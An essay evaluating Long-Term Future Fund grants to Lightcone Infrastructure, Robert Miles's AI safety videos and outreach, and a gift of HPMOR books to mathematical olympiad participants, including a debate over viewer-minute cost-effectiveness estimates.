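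The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported Lightcone, and Lightcone has asked the public for donations. A fundraising appeal reproduced by Longterm Wiki listed LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a site for technical research) and Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley that hosts conferences and researchers. In it, Lightcone called itself "the best bet you have for converting money into good futures for humanity". The blogger Scott Alexander has promoted a Lightcone fundraiser, and Scene Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* quotes him crediting Lightcone with many of the resources his readers enjoy.

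### Is such infrastructure worth paying for?

A forum is a natural thing for donors to fund, because thousands of people can benefit from it without any one of them having a reason to pay. It can also help funders find people, and a public record of someone's thinking can save some of the time that managers need to vet a stranger. In the discussion of the August 2019 grants, a reader noticed that most of the recent independent researchers had little presence online, and named five people whose writing on LessWrong seemed more promising. Habryka said he was usually excited when active contributors applied, but few did. One of the five, John Wentworth, received $30,000 from the fund that November.

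In the same discussion, another commenter expected Habryka to be biased towards people who liked using LessWrong, and thought that anyone who followed only that site would get a distorted picture of AI safety research. Grantmakers can find it easier to fund a forum's regular users, whom they already know, than researchers who publish elsewhere.

The benefits are also hard to measure. Nobody knows how much of the research on LessWrong would have appeared on another site, or whether a cheaper forum would have served nearly as well. A large campus is riskier than a website because it has to be maintained even when a major donor leaves. But Lightcone's users can see whether its services work, while most donors could not assess MIRI's private research or CFAR's plans in the same way.

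The concern about concentrated influence is harder to dismiss. Habryka has run the forum where many applicants publish while helping to decide who gets grants, so an applicant might reasonably hesitate to criticise him. Lightcone Commons, the platform that will distribute most of the LTFF's remaining money, adds to his influence. According to *Closing the LTFF*, Lightcone has waived its usual 5% fee on that money, so it will not profit directly from the transfer. But Habryka will still take part in the first round, which Lightcone expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The platform limits what he can do alone, because several evaluators rank the projects and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely.

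## Robert Miles's videos and other public communication

The fund's public lists include four grants to Robert Miles, worth $275,537 in total. He may have received more, because the lists leave out most of 2021. The 2019 and 2020 grants, worth $99,000 together, paid mainly for videos. The two later grants paid for broader outreach, including a website.

### The case for the videos

When Miles applied in 2019, he had his own YouTube channel and appeared on Computerphile, a popular channel about computer science. He wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real and growing field with hard, unsolved problems and jobs to fill. He also wanted to give people in the field clear explanations to share, in place of technical documents that nobody would read. He hoped the work would make him study the research closely enough to become a technical researcher.

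Habryka made the case for the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund report on that round. He thought video was an excellent way to explain ideas, and pointed to Khan Academy and the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Many people were writing about the long-term future, but Miles was the only person he knew who had worked seriously at getting better at video. Miles was also helping existing organisations make videos about their own ideas.

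Habryka also liked how Miles presented the subject. Miles treated AI safety as mostly a computer science problem, which made it part of his viewers' profession, and he did not divide AI researchers into good and bad camps. He tried to interest future researchers rather than just reach the largest possible audience. He asked people at MIRI and the AI company DeepMind which concepts needed better explanations.

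Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views. His Computerphile videos often passed 100,000, even on topics like logical uncertainty and corrigibility (a term Miles coined for an AI system's openness to correction by people). The gap suggests that much of his reach in 2019 depended on a channel other people had built, but the Computerphile views also show that he could interest a large audience in difficult material.

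In the previous round, Miles had asked for money to make videos with RAISE, a project to teach AI safety. Habryka had doubts about the product RAISE was developing, and thought Miles would do more good by making his own videos and helping other organisations. The 2019 grant still left Miles free to work with RAISE if he thought that was best.

In the discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendations, one reader dismissed the grant as $39,000 for "unsuccessful youtube videos", and another thought the fund's managers or MIRI could make such videos quickly for much less. A CEA employee replied that few people can write a good script and explain things well on camera, that most organisations do it badly, and that Miles already had an audience. Another reader called $39,000 for a year of such work "a bit of a steal".

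The defenders had the better argument about price. But one of them had been thinking of supporting Miles through the donation site Patreon, and was glad that the fund had supported him. Small donors could evidently find Miles without a fund, so the grant probably replaced some money he would have received anyway. It also gave him a known income for the year, which makes full-time work easier to plan.

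### A larger audience and wider outreach

Habryka treated the $60,000 grant in 2020 mostly as a renewal and repeated his earlier reasons. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* report, the average audience for Miles's videos had grown about fivefold, and each video usually drew more than 100,000 views. Habryka wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through Miles's channel. He had no survey to support this figure, and he was very unsure how much engagement the views represented.

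He also raised a worry he had not mentioned in 2019. He thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that time would be bad. Rapid growth could make researchers harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas, and attract people without the background or talent to contribute much. He trusted Miles to watch for this and to change course if necessary.

A 5% chance of harm is not a strong objection by itself, since the harm would have to be 19 times as large as the benefit to cancel it out. But a channel's success would make this kind of harm worse. Miles would also struggle to detect it, because he cannot tell from viewing statistics whether new arrivals are helping or hindering the field.

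The later grants also paid for other people's work. The March 2023 grant paid people to write for AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI safety. The next grant, three times the size of Miles's first, covered contractors as well as his own stipend. Habryka's original argument for funding Miles was based on his unusual skill with video. Funding writers and contractors also requires confidence that he can choose and manage other people, and his videos provide little evidence of that. Written answers are easier to keep up to date in such a fast-changing field, because an editor can correct a page in minutes, while a video usually has to be remade.

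### Putting a value on the audience

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare what AI safety channels achieve per dollar. Both work with Manifund, a platform that funds such projects. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the audience's importance, with a score of 1 for a random person from the world's population. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, with a score of 1 for an average video by Miles. If someone would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, the other video scores 0.5. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the rater wants to spread.

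Abramovitch took the views and lengths of the videos on Miles's channel and assumed that people watched a third of each video, which gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He found records of about $300,000 from the LTFF over three years, inferred a cost of about $100,000 a year, and multiplied by ten years to get $1 million. That makes 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar.

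Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a score of 12, and the other two factors were both 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, somewhat above the 150 to 300 that he considered typical of good channels.

Miles replied that this was far too low. His channel's statistics showed 46.4 million minutes of viewing, and the estimate had left out Computerphile. By his calculation, his Computerphile videos on AI had added another 97.3 million minutes, or 74.8 million without the earliest ones, made before he had funding. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in total. He concluded that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

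The result depends heavily on which of these corrections one accepts:

| Assumptions | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted for quality (× 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| Measured viewing on Miles's channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| Also counting later Computerphile videos | 121.2 million | $1 million | 121 | 1,455 |
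| Same viewing, but only grants as costs | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 404 | 4,849 |

The last row is too generous. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, and Miles had paid for his early work himself. The Computerphile figures also include the viewers but leave out other people's costs of filming the videos and building the channel. The second row is the safest of the four, though it may be a little harsh, since some of the fund's money went to projects other than videos.

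Miles's high score depends even more on the 12 for his audience. When one commenter ranked ten channels by views per dollar, using the original costs and not adjusting for quality, Miles came seventh. Abramovitch chose the 12 after asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch also argued that Computerphile had brought Miles the kind of viewers people in the field most want, young people who enjoy science and hard problems.

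Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos himself, objected that people thought of Miles first because he had started first and was one of the few who showed his face. Trazzi found it excessive to rate Miles's audience three times as highly as that of Rational Animations, an animated channel. His own TikTok videos had scored badly, which gave him an interest in the matter, but his objection is reasonable. Nearly all of the 50 people Abramovitch questioned were at a San Francisco venue called Mox or at a social event, and he accepted that this skewed the sample towards people close to the field.

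Their answers are still the best evidence that Miles's videos change careers. Drew Spartz, who runs another of the channels, also wrote that a large share of people in AI safety say they got into the field through Miles. If the fund's grants had brought in only the three people Abramovitch happened to meet, the fund would have spent about $92,000 per person, less than he assumed for one year of Miles's work. There are probably many more such people, but some of them may have watched videos that Miles made before the fund supported him, and others might have found the field without him.

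A reader of the Manifund version of Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* thought Miles was too exceptional to be the reference for Qf and suggested using videos by the AI company Anthropic instead. Changing the reference would raise or lower every channel's score by the same proportion, so their ranking would stay the same.

The dispute over Miles's figures matters much less than whether minutes of viewing are worth counting at all. One commenter compared them to the number of bednets a charity hands out, as opposed to the cases of malaria it prevents. 80,000 Hours, which now has its own video channel, estimated that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. That hundredfold range is far wider than the disagreement over Miles's figures. Video viewers are less engaged and less likely to be the people 80,000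 Hours hopes to reach, though they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the videos.

Abramovitch also acknowledged that his analysis was limited by measuring only average results, while a donor needs to know the effect of an additional dollar. Miles gave some indication of that effect when he wrote that, in retrospect, he should have been spending more. If he is right, the fund could have offered him larger grants sooner.

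### Harry Potter for young mathematicians

The communication grant that drew the most criticism in 2019 was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. A private donor eventually paid the money. Mikhail Yagudin of EA Russia had requested it to give the book to participants in the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. About 650 young people were each to receive a set of four hardbacks, totaling some 2,000 pages and costing up to $43.

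In the Long-Term Future Fund report, Habryka divided his case into how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad participants were the right readers, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

He wrote that many of the leading people in his community, including some of that round's grantees and some of the fund's managers, had joined it because of the book. He thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well. Readers follow the characters as they form hypotheses, test them and give them up, and the plot contains enough clues for a careful reader to solve its mysteries in advance. The characters also care about humanity's long-term future and act on it.

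This evidence comes from the people who joined the community and ignores everyone else who read the book. Habryka noted that hundreds of thousands had read it. If 500 out of 200,000 readers had joined, the same rate among 650 olympiad participants would produce one or two people. The grant therefore made sense only if the participants were much more receptive than typical readers, or much more valuable.

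Habryka argued that they were. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence, and to a lesser degree for conscientiousness and creativity. Most participants have not yet chosen a university, so a new idea can still change their plans. He had also been impressed by the altruism and ambition of the students at SPARC, a summer programme for a similar group. A commenter cited a 2018 finding by Agarwal and Gaule that gold medallists at the international olympiad were 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, than PhD graduates of the top ten American programmes. This is good evidence that olympiads find exceptional mathematicians, but it is not evidence about whether a novel would influence them.

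Habryka's argument was weakest on the team, which was working with SPARC and with the group that had printed the book in Russian. That group had raised money from the public to distribute more than 7,000 copies. The recipients would be minors, and Habryka was reassured that the olympiads' organisers, who had experience of protecting young people, would hand out the books themselves.

In the forum discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendations, a commenter named Morgan argued that the grant to give books to winners of mathematics competitions fell short of the EA movement's own standards of evidence. Morgan pointed out that several cheaper books explain effective altruism directly and that a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer is free online. Morgan also doubted that the winners needed lessons in reasoning, and worried that EA Russia had promised the books before it had the money.

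Yagudin answered that he had promised nothing and had only asked the organisers whether they would accept the books if he found a sponsor. They were willing because they had read the novel, and he did not think they would hand out the books Morgan preferred. Habryka said it would be wrong to recruit school students into a movement, and that he wanted to help them think more clearly, especially about the long term. Ben Pace added that many of his fellow students at Oxford could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics to practical problems.

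These answers deal with the other books, but they undermine the first part of Habryka's case. His evidence for the book's effect was that people had joined his community after reading it. If the aim was better reasoning, he needed evidence that the book improves reasoning, and he offered little beyond his opinion of it. The application also made the aim less clear by proposing to add a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality.

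Other commenters worried about the movement's reputation, since some people look down on fan fiction or think this example is badly written. One said the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. Habryka replied that little in the books would link them to effective altruism, so the worst result would probably be that some students disliked a novel. Making the grant privately would have been a poor solution, because the fund asks donors to trust its judgement.

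The more practical commenters asked whether anyone would want 2,000 pages they had not requested. They suggested giving only the first 17 chapters, as CFAR did at its workshops, or dividing the story into six less intimidating volumes. Habryka had lent his own printed set to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the story if he had sent only a link or lent only the opening chapters. Short booklets had worked less well for him. Yagudin said he had no time to experiment before the girls' olympiad but would consider the suggestions for the international one.

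The viewer-minute method allows a rough comparison with Miles's videos. If all 650 recipients had read the whole novel at a page a minute, the grant would have bought about 46 minutes of reading per dollar, against 32 minutes of viewing in the original estimate for Miles. To match him, about two thirds of the recipients would have had to finish the novel, or fewer than a quarter if a minute of reading is worth three minutes of video. However, the novel teaches general habits of thought rather than AI safety, which is the subject of Miles's videos.

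Habryka had planned to see how the gifts turned out before supporting similar ones at other competitions. But the managers had little time to check on past grants, and he expected to follow up mainly when a grantee applied again.
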